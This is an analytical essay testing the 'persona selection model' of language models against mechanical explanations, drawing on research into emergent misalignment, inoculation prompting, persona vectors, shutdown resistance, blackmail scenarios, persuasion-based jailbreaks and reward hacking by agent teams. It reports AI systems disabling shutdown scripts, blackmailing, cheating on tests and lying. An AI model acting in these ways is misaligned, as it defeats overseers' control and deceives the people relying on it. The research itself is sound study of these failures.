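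Marks and colleagues apply human terms to the Assistant, and say it may be a mistake to apply them to the network that simulates it. Anthropic's shorter version of *The persona selection model* compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing that of Hamlet, who isn't real. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the character explains everything a chatbot does or is the same in every conversation, or that the model always stays in character or plays the part well. These qualifications are sensible, but a defender of the idea can use any of them to explain away a failed forecast.

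### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Marks and colleagues trace the idea to Jacob Andreas and a writer known as janus, who in 2022 both described models as simulating agents or characters, and to later authors including Murray Shanahan. Researchers came across the most famous evidence for it in 2025.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it has a security hole. In one, a user building a health app wants to read in patients' insurance details, and the assistant uses a function whose documentation includes a warning never to use it on data from an untrusted source.

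The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions the researchers had chosen beforehand, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

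The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. This rules out the simplest mechanical explanation, that insecure code by itself damages the model.

Betley and colleagues also showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising. A popular summary, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), makes the stronger claim that AI safety experts failed to predict the result. Persona ideas had evidently not led the field to expect it. But nobody had asked the researchers to apply those ideas, so the survey doesn't show what a careful user of the forecasting rule would have predicted.

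The rule also predicts only the direction of a change, not its size. With the invented numbers above, the malicious character would be more than 99% probable after ten examples, and GPT-4o was trained on thousands. Real training changes a model much less. Marks has since stressed that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in these models, and that he claims only that it is more common than before the training.

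### Whether the opposite result would have fitted too

One critic in the discussion below *The persona selection model* argues that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm. If GPT-4o had stayed friendly after learning to write insecure code, a supporter could have said that it was playing a well-meaning but incompetent programmer.

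Marks replied that the examples don't look like ordinary incompetence. He estimated that about one in six gives every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. He also argued that if malicious people are more likely than others to write such code, training on it should make malice more probable, whatever proportion of bad programmers are malicious. The critic answered that real programmers do these things every day out of laziness. He suspected hindsight, and said that only a forecast registered before the result could rule it out.

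Marks has the stronger argument about direction, since it is hard to see how secretly inserting security holes could make someone seem less malicious. But the dispute shows that two experts can apply the rule to the same training data and expect different results. A developer could reduce this problem by asking a panel of people, before training, what sort of person would write each answer, and using their ratings as the forecast.

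Marks also said that he wouldn't have taken the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against his account. That can be consistent with taking its presence as strong evidence for the account. Suppose emergent misalignment had a 30% chance of appearing under the persona account and a 3% chance under other accounts. Its appearance would favour the persona account by ten to one, while its absence would count against the account only slightly, by a ratio of 0.70 to 0.97. But nobody wrote down the 30% in advance. Marks adds that emergent misalignment helped persuade him of the persona view, so for him it can't also be a test of that view.

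Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. The critic conceded that this result would be harder to reverse. But it is also easy to expect without thinking about characters, because archaic bird names occur in old books that describe a country with 38 states. Training on the names should therefore make answers from that period more likely.

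### When the user asks for bad behaviour

The control with the computer security class suggested a remedy. A developer who can't remove bad examples from the training data can change the instructions to ask for the bad behaviour. In 2025, researchers developed this into a method called inoculation prompting. Anthropic had trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, which led the model to sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. With inoculation prompting, where the instructions explicitly asked for cheating, these effects disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

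A mechanical account also predicts that inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour during training, will limit how far that behaviour spreads. Training reduces an error of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. If insecure code has a probability of 1% after an ordinary request, the error is 4.6. If the user has asked for insecure code and its probability is 90%, the error is only 0.1, so training has little to change and less of that change could spread to other behaviour. Inoculation prompting therefore confirms a practical recommendation of the persona account but does not favour that account over the mechanical one.

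The failures of inoculation prompting are more informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects several, although it supports the persona view. Models trained with inoculation prompts still misbehave if someone tries to bring the behaviour out. In one study, which did not involve emergent misalignment, the method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues found that three methods developers use against misalignment all reduced it but did not eliminate it. The remaining misalignment appeared only after certain cues in the prompt, including harmless phrases and even phrases that meant the opposite of the original instruction.

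If a model has learned to link certain wording with certain outputs, an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger those outputs because it uses similar words. The idea that the model is playing a character wouldn't lead us to expect this, since a child who played a bully in the school play shouldn't start bullying when a teacher mentions kindness. The mechanical description fits better, although nobody appears to have predicted the result from it.

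### Persona features and vectors

If a model plays characters, we should expect to find traces of them inside it. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few texts. Their work circulated in 2025, before Marks and colleagues published their account. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad examples and found several features that had become more active. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

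The model gave more misaligned answers when the researchers artificially strengthened this feature and fewer when they weakened it. They could also use the feature to predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment. OpenAI, where the team worked, concludes that emergent misalignment works by strengthening a misaligned persona in the model.

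Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2025 with persona vectors. A persona vector for a trait is the difference between the model's average internal activity when it displays the trait and when it doesn't:

v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding the vector for evil to a model's activity makes its answers more evil. Instructions and training data that encourage a trait both shift the model's activity along the same vector, as one would expect if training and instructions are two ways of choosing a character. Before training, they could also use the vectors to identify data that would make a model worse.

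These results could easily have been different, since post-training might have built the Assistant from scratch, with no connection to the villains in novels. But "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of a numerical pattern. A feature that is active on villains' lines might represent a character who says such things or just hostile text, and strengthening it would produce hostile answers in both cases. Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be biased in favour of their account, because researchers may find features left over from pre-training easier to interpret than new ones.

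### Stories about AI in the training data

If the Assistant is an AI character, the model's idea of it should depend on the AI characters it has read about, many of which are villains. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) by pre-training models on different collections of text. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the finished assistants behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

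Of the results that Marks and colleagues discuss, this comes closest to a successful prediction. The study came out a month before their account, but Marks says they had already finished a draft, so they can't have built the account to fit the study. But Tice and colleagues set out to test the same idea themselves, and a simple mechanical account leads to the same prediction, because a model trained on more text about helpful AI should produce more text like it. According to *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, later results by Korbak and colleagues suggest that the effect doesn't extend far beyond situations like those in the documents and is small compared with that of reinforcement learning.

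A second result from the same study fits the persona account poorly. Tice and colleagues trained four models, which had different pre-training data, on each of three sets of bad examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. All four became misaligned in every case, including the one pre-trained on the extra stories about good AI. The persona account might lead us to expect those stories to protect the model, since they had made a malicious Assistant less probable from the start.

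A supporter can reply that thousands of bad examples outweigh any starting probability. In the invented example above, making the malicious character ten times less probable at first would delay its rise by at most three or four examples. But training that followed the formula that closely would also make a model malicious almost all the time, which does not happen. Until someone specifies how strongly each example counts, a supporter can choose the strength that fits each result.

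The table shows when researchers first reported each of these results, and whether someone could have expected it without thinking about characters.

| Result | First reported | When Marks and colleagues wrote | Expected without characters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unrequested insecure code causes broad misalignment | February 2025 | Known, and part of what persuaded Marks | Perhaps, if hostile texts of different kinds resemble one another |
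| Training on requested insecure code does not | February 2025 | Known | Yes, because the request already makes such code likely |
| Archaic bird names bring other nineteenth-century answers | 2025 | Known | Yes, because both occur in old books |
| A feature active on villains' lines controls misalignment | 2025 | Known | Partly, if the feature stands for hostile text |
| Stories about AI change the later assistant | January 2026 | Published, but after they had a draft | Yes, because the assistant's text resembles the stories |
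| Good stories do not protect against later bad training | January 2026 | Published, but after they had a draft | Yes, if recent training outweighs earlier training |

### Behaviour that fits no character

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem to contradict their account, because hardly any character in a book behaves in these ways. Models have miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" and claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its chain of thought that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of words and punctuation that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

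Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to play the Assistant but does it badly. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as to hide a coded message in the digits. Marks and colleagues would count only the last kind of case as evidence against their account. They think the model doesn't know how many Rs there are. For the sum, they suggest that it has two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as someone who says no to trick questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. They compare the meaningless strings to getting the author drunk.

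"It is acting badly" is a protective assumption of the kind Lakatos described, though for the sum it could lead to a new prediction. If the model says no because it suspects a trick, it should make the mistake less often when the same sum appears in a shopping list. A mechanical account is more useful for letter counting. Models receive text as tokens, not letters, so one would expect mistakes about individual letters, and fewer of them when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. The persona account is compatible with these mistakes, but nobody could have used it to predict which ones a model would make.

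Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely different from that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their view that a model plays a character. Very little behaviour would meet that standard, since fiction includes lying robots, insane computers and machines that want to turn the world into paperclips.

They accept one result as evidence against a strict version of their account, in which a post-trained model is still only a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. The user was about to toss a coin and would ask for a calculation with dice on heads, or a plan to poison a city's water supply on tails. A neutral predictor should treat the coin as fair, but Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations of this experiment, the base model stayed close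 to even odds, while the post-trained model favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the model may tend to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters the model plays. They do not think the result settles which is right. The experiment is still valuable because it contradicted the definite claim that the Assistant's preferences affect only what the Assistant says.

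### A forecast about lying

*The Persona Selection Model* makes some forecasts that had not been tested when it appeared. One concerns system prompts, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before a conversation and often wants to keep secret. To protect the secret, a developer could train the chatbot to say that it can't disclose what the prompt contains, or to lie and say "I do not have a system prompt". By the forecasting rule, training a model to tell this lie should make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. On a mechanical account, the denials should spread mainly to similar questions.

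Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The closest experiment is by Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*. They asked the model Qwen 2.5 32B to judge from each of 400 blog posts whether the author was male or female, and made it commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on wrong ones, and looked for dishonesty on other tasks. On questions about subjects the Chinese government censors, the two kinds of training changed the answers by the same amount. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same result.

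The model may have lacked the information that its answers were wrong, in which case it was learning an error and not a lie. To check this, Africa and Pfau selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong answer and used a probe to read the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe identified the right answer 74% of the time, so the model usually had the information. A copy trained on these arguments became somewhat more likely to repeat the official Chinese line, but it was no more likely to lie under pressure in a separate test. Instructing the model to play a deceiver also made no consistent difference.

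This counts against a simple version of the forecast, in which training on any falsehood makes a model generally dishonest. It is weaker evidence about chatbots that deny having a system prompt. Such a denial contradicts text in the chatbot's input, while a bad guess about a stranger looks like an ordinary mistake even if some part of the model has better information.

Researchers could test this forecast directly with few resources. They could train one copy of a model to deny that it has a system prompt and another to decline to disclose it, using the same number of examples for each. They could then compare how often the copies lie about unrelated things, such as whether they ran a test they had promised to run. If the two copies lied equally often, the forecast would be wrong.

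### Predicting a character's mistakes

The Qwen3-32B study tested another consequence of the account. If a model predicts what its character would say, it should repeat the character's mistakes, even when it has learned the correct facts. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly believes nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at high temperatures. They trained the model on the documents and then asked it about the facts, telling it in some conversations that it was Qwen3 and in others that it was Claude.

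Before the experiment, the researchers set out two hypotheses. If the model predicts what a character would say, it should state the falsehood when told it is Qwen3 and the truth when told it is Claude. If the model has Qwen3's values and all of its own knowledge, it should tell the truth under both names, since Qwen3 is supposed to be honest and harmless.

The model usually behaved somewhat like a predictor of a character when the falsehoods were harmless ones about biochemistry, stating them more often when it answered as Qwen3. It did this much less with dangerous falsehoods. When the researchers put the training documents in the prompt instead, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't state it as fact. They also taught the model facts from 2025 and told it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model faithfully playing Qwen3 should then have said it didn't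 know those facts, but it did so in only 5% or 6% of cases as Qwen3, compared with 2% as Claude and none without a name.

The researchers had thought a much stronger effect was plausible and regard the result as negative, which makes it good evidence by the standards of a fair test. The result is also relevant to the distinction between the character and the network, because the researchers found it accurate enough for most purposes to describe the model as simply being Qwen3. That description still uses beliefs and values, but it doesn't include a separate actor playing a character.

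### How consistent the bad character is

If narrow training selects a character, the character's traits should appear together, and different kinds of bad training that suggest the same sort of person should have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports. On 168 questions about other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers also took fixed pairs of good and bad answers and measured how far training had moved each model towards the bad one. On ten pairs held back for checking, each model had moved towards the bad answer in nine. The financial and sports models moved just as far as the medical model, even though the bad answers had all come from the medical model.

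Human psychology may even help predict differences between bad characters. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, three traits that psychologists often study together. The researchers first studied people and found that lying to deceive others was most strongly associated with narcissism. They then trained models to have each trait and gave them a deception task. The narcissistic models told the most deceptive lies, an average of 1.62, compared with 1.53 for psychopathic models, 1.43 for Machiavellian models and 1.03 for ordinary models.

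Someone who knew only the everyday meanings of the trait names would probably have expected the Machiavellian models to lie most, so the data on people predicted the result better than the stereotype did. The ranking of the three traits is less certain than the general increase, because the differences between traits are small compared with the variation within each.

Traits can also spread from milder training data. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on first-person reactions changed related behaviour, such as how large a share a model claimed in a negotiation. The forecasting rule would predict this, since people who react in a certain way usually hold the beliefs that go with it.

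Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that training that makes a model misaligned also damages its ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. They test this by having models answer a standard questionnaire about moral values while playing different people. "Moral susceptibility" is higher when the answers vary more between characters, and "moral robustness" is higher when they vary less when the model plays the same character repeatedly. A model that had only switched to playing a villain should still be able to play a nun and a soldier convincingly when asked, but one whose ability had collapsed would give similar answers for both, or different answers each time it played the nun.

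*Persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment* draws a related distinction. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over the roles r that the model might play:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r).

Bad training might change P(r | x), so that the model more often picks a villain's role, or it might change P(y | x, r), so that every role becomes worse. Clearly telling the model to be a conscientious doctor should help in the first case, but in the second the doctor will give bad advice too. A forecaster who says only that training has made the Assistant more malicious hasn't said which change occurred.

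### How much depends on the training

The content of the bad examples may matter less than the persona account implies. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, describes models trained on two kinds of harmless answers. Models trained on answers about aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and models trained on scatological answers gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%). Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. The studies were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can become misaligned without being trained on malicious examples.

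A supporter of the persona account could plausibly argue that someone who constantly talks about excrement is probably unpleasant in other ways, but it is harder to link a person's taste in art to bad character. The paper instead attributes the effect to a shift away from the model's usual kind of text. This explanation predicts that very unusual but plainly kind examples should also produce some misalignment, which the persona account gives no reason to expect.

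Emergent misalignment also depends on the amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models generally became more misaligned (correlation 0.67). The models learned their training task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early could avoid the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance. For models that the researchers could train only through a company's service, making each training adjustment smaller removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

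The effect of size fits the persona account, because a larger model has probably learned more about what kinds of people do what. The effect of stopping early fits less well. Models could apparently learn to give the bad answers first and become malicious only with further training, but if a model learns to write insecure code by inferring that the Assistant is malicious, the malice should appear along with the code. Someone using the forecasting rule alone would also have expected misalignment in far more than two of the models, since the examples give the same evidence about the Assistant whichever model is trained on them.

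Some of these disagreements may be about measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the result of 2 out of 12. It also reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine might be playing a poisoner, or it might have become worse at medicine. The paper therefore pairs each set of bad examples with a similar harmless set and measures ability alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It concluded in November 2026 that nobody yet knows why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

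The persona account could also become less accurate as post-training grows, because a model that learns more from rewards and less from human text is less likely to resemble any character in that text. Anthropic acknowledges this. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical essay, accepts that the persona theory seems to work for current systems but doubts that it will work for much more capable ones. Marks and colleagues write that their account did not seem to become a weaker guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an intuition. They could test that intuition by writing down, before each new round of training, which traits they expect to change and by how much.

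## Behavioural experiments that set human-like explanations against simpler ones

Researchers can also test a human-like explanation by changing the model's situation, without retraining it. If a model resists being switched off because it wants to survive, it should resist in some situations where a model with a simpler reason would comply. Such experiments cover shutdown, the chain of thought, persuasion, and cheating in teams of agents.

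### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, asked models to solve a series of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The model could use the computer freely, so it could disable the script and carry on. Palisade published its first results in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the full study of thirteen models, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

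These models may have resisted shutdown because they wanted to live, or because they had a job to finish and nobody had told them whether finishing it mattered more than shutting down. The two explanations lead to different predictions. A model that values its own survival should resist even when the instructions are clear, resist more if the shutdown is permanent, and still resist after finishing the job. A model that is only trying to finish the job should do none of these things.

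Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda checked all three in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
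| Told this, and that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs of each. When a model never fails in n runs, its true failure rate is very probably below 3/n, which is 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the two OpenAI models.

The 7% compliance rate is less alarming than it looks, because Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem and so trigger the shutdown. In many of the other runs, the model sabotaged nothing and tried to hand in its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. In the third condition, the researchers told Gemini what took priority and also told it to keep requesting problems, because they had noticed that it sometimes did nothing,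 apparently thinking that this was how to let itself be shut down. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from the latter instruction.

A larger weakness is that Gemini's chain of thought often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first condition and 89% in the second. If a model takes the threat to be fictional, its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do in real danger. The experiment therefore removes a reason to believe in a survival drive but doesn't show that there isn't one, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda also conclude.

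Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions too, with less success. Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, which is true when the instructions mention shutdown. When they didn't, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

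The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers have since replied that they never claimed the models had a general wish to survive, and that they too attribute most of the resistance to a drive to complete the task. They add that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard each side searched.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind study raised a different objection, that a model may well work out that staying on helps it finish a task, and then obey anyway because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. Nanda replied that the results are consistent with this narrow, task-specific reasoning and give no additional evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter said he was worried about the narrow kind, because it would apply to many tasks and developers can't write an instruction for every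 harmful shortcut. Neither view predicts resistance when the instructions are clear. They differ about situations that no instruction covers, which the experiment didn't include.

So the evidence favours one agent-like explanation, which ascribes to the model the goal of finishing the task, over another that is closer to human feeling. A mechanical explanation, that training had rewarded completed tasks, would have led to much the same expectations as the goal-based one, and neither team set out to distinguish between them.

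A related experiment examined blackmail in a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. A model reads in a company's emails that a manager plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Their chains of thought included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like admissions of motive.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences made any difference. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. At each sentence they had the model write the rest again, 100 times, and compared the outcomes when the sentence's content was present with those when it never reappeared. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

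D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where p and q are the probabilities of each outcome a without and with the content. For statements about self-preservation, D was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan mattered more.

This is good evidence that such statements are not the cause of the blackmail, but weaker evidence against a survival goal, because a model could have one without writing it down.

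### Chain of thought as thinking

When a person shows their working, we expect it to explain the answer, and we expect bad working to produce bad answers. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people should not expect this of a chain of thought. They accept that the text improves answers, but suggest that it may do so merely as a useful addition to the prompt. For a task T, a model could learn to produce some text A such that

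P(right answer | T + A) > P(right answer | T).

Nothing in this requires A to make sense to a human reader.

The two views differ about what should happen if a model learns from working that belongs to a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. They used a standard search method called A*, which always explores next the square with the lowest value of

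f = g + h,

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. Each example contained a maze, a record of every step of the search, and the solution. Because the steps follow exact rules, a program could check any record that a model wrote.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 examples. On mazes like those in training, a model that had seen only solutions got 10% right, and one that had also seen correct search records got 80%. They trained a third model on records swapped between mazes, so that each record described a search through a different maze. This model got 83% right, although none of the records it wrote was valid for the maze it was given. On a second type of maze, the model trained on swapped records got 89% right, compared with 56% for the one trained on correct records.

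Someone who thought of the record as the model's working-out would have expected the swapped records to be useless or worse. However, these were small models that had never learned human language, and the swapped records still had the right form. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped records in the same training set, accuracy fell, then rose again as swapped records came to make up most of the set. The researchers suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern, whatever it means.

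A later study by some of the same researchers, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), complicates the earlier results. They used artificial school mathematics problems in which they could set the number of operations needed. They trained models on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would get about 15%.

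| Working seen in training | 15 operations or fewer | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 99 | 83 | 58 |
| Correct, with 10% shuffled | 100 | 99 | 84 | 60 |
| Swapped from other problems | 82 | 20 | 17 | 17 |

The 82% comes almost entirely from short problems. The swapped model answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, but on long ones it did barely better than always answering zero. This fits the comparison with a person, since a pupil can do a short sum in her head but needs real working for a long one. The earlier maze result doesn't fit this pattern, because the model that learned only solutions failed most mazes, yet swapped records greatly improved its performance.

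The shuffled row shows that the working doesn't have to be perfect. None of the working that this model wrote passed the checking program, but one misplaced word is enough to fail, and text with some of its words out of order can still contain most of the useful intermediate results. Even models trained only on correct working sometimes reached the right answer by an invalid route, which happened in 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems.

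Studies of larger models give reason for similar caution. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models that learned from chains of thought ending in wrong answers got most of the improvement that correct ones would have produced. This doesn't show that the content is irrelevant, because a long chain of thought can contain a lot of good mathematics before its final mistake. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after it learned from another model's chains of thought. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of faulty reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Anyone who judged the later version's explanations by its answers would therefore have trusted them too much.

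Comparing the length of a chain of thought with human effort is also risky. People usually think longer about harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found that a model's chains of thought were longer for harder mazes when the mazes resembled those in training (a correlation of 0.40), but not when they were of an unfamiliar type (0.02). Some models wrote very long chains of thought for a grid with no walls in the way, where the answer was obvious.

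The text of a chain of thought can still affect the answer. Earlier experimenters often inserted a handwritten sentence, saw little change and concluded that the content didn't matter much. Macar and colleagues found that such edits barely altered how often models blackmailed. But when they inserted sentences that had the desired meaning and were written by the model itself, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. The models had tended to ignore or overwrite sentences unlike their own writing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives another reason small edits do little: chains of thought are repetitive, so a model can recover a lost step from the others.

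The text can also carry an influence it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that didn't mention it. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of that chain of thought. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The text therefore passed on the hint's effect, but someone reading it for its stated reasons would have missed the hint.

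A chain of thought is therefore often useful for predicting an answer but less reliable as an explanation of it. People may not distinguish between these two uses. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw answers they couldn't check. Those who also saw the chain of thought, or a summary of it, trusted both right and wrong answers more.

### Persuasion

If models respond to social pressure as people do, methods that persuade people should also work on models. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested seven principles of persuasion that Cialdini had described in people, such as deferring to authority and wanting to be consistent with earlier commitments. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug. It complied with 72% of the requests that used one of the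 principles and 33% of those that didn't.

The principles came from decades of research on people, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the model, and they might have had no effect. But the experiment can't show why they worked. Human text contains many exchanges in which someone appeals to authority and the other person gives way. On a purely mechanical account, a model trained on that text should reproduce the pattern without feeling any pressure, so the mechanical and human-like accounts both predict the increase. GPT-4o mini was also a small model from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current models.

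Another of Cialdini's principles is social proof, people's tendency to do what they see others doing. Later experiments have tested for a similar tendency, mostly in newer models.

### Cheating in teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agent was instructed not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. It could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

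In most experiments, agents could open a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it. Vaid wrote down the design, the analysis and a range of expected results before each experiment. Research on human norms shows that people become more willing to break a rule when they see someone else break it and get approval, so he predicted that acceptance would drive the copying.

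He also discusses a simpler explanation. Models readily imitate examples in their input, and the record contained code that passed when every honest attempt had failed. An agent might copy the cheat as a working method, regardless of what the group approved of. In that case the label should make little difference. A third possibility is the score-seeking hypothesis from the worked example on fair tests, that the agent's goal is to get its work accepted by the easiest route.

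Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All three explanations fit these results, so the experiments that changed one detail at a time are more informative.

Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted than when the same cheat had a rejection, a reversed acceptance or no label. The odds ratio was 22, equivalent, for example, to a fall from 96% to about 52%. But most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. In one experiment, 68% copied the cheat even though the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still used it. Seeing a colleague caught and punished would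 normally deter a person, but an agent looking for a method can run the visible tests and confirm that the rejected code passes them.

Warnings worked more as they might among people. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid had predicted that a warning would help least after acceptance. Yet a message from the cheater recommending the cheat made little difference (53 of 84 cheated). Nor did an honest agent's note in the record explaining why it had stopped (78 of 84, compared with 81 without the note).

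Agents also cheated when they had no example of cheating to imitate. A single sentence stating that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone with an empty record. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams with an empty record cheated. The agents working alone had no teammate to follow and no method to copy, so this supports the score-seeking hypothesis. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents could see six honest teammates fail.

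The table compares the three explanations. Vaid fixed only his own predictions in advance, so the other entries apply the explanations to results already known.

| Result | Human social norms | A method to copy | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all copy an accepted cheat | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Fewer copy if the label is missing or negative | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
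| 68% copy after the cheater is penalised | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| A warning helps less after acceptance | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
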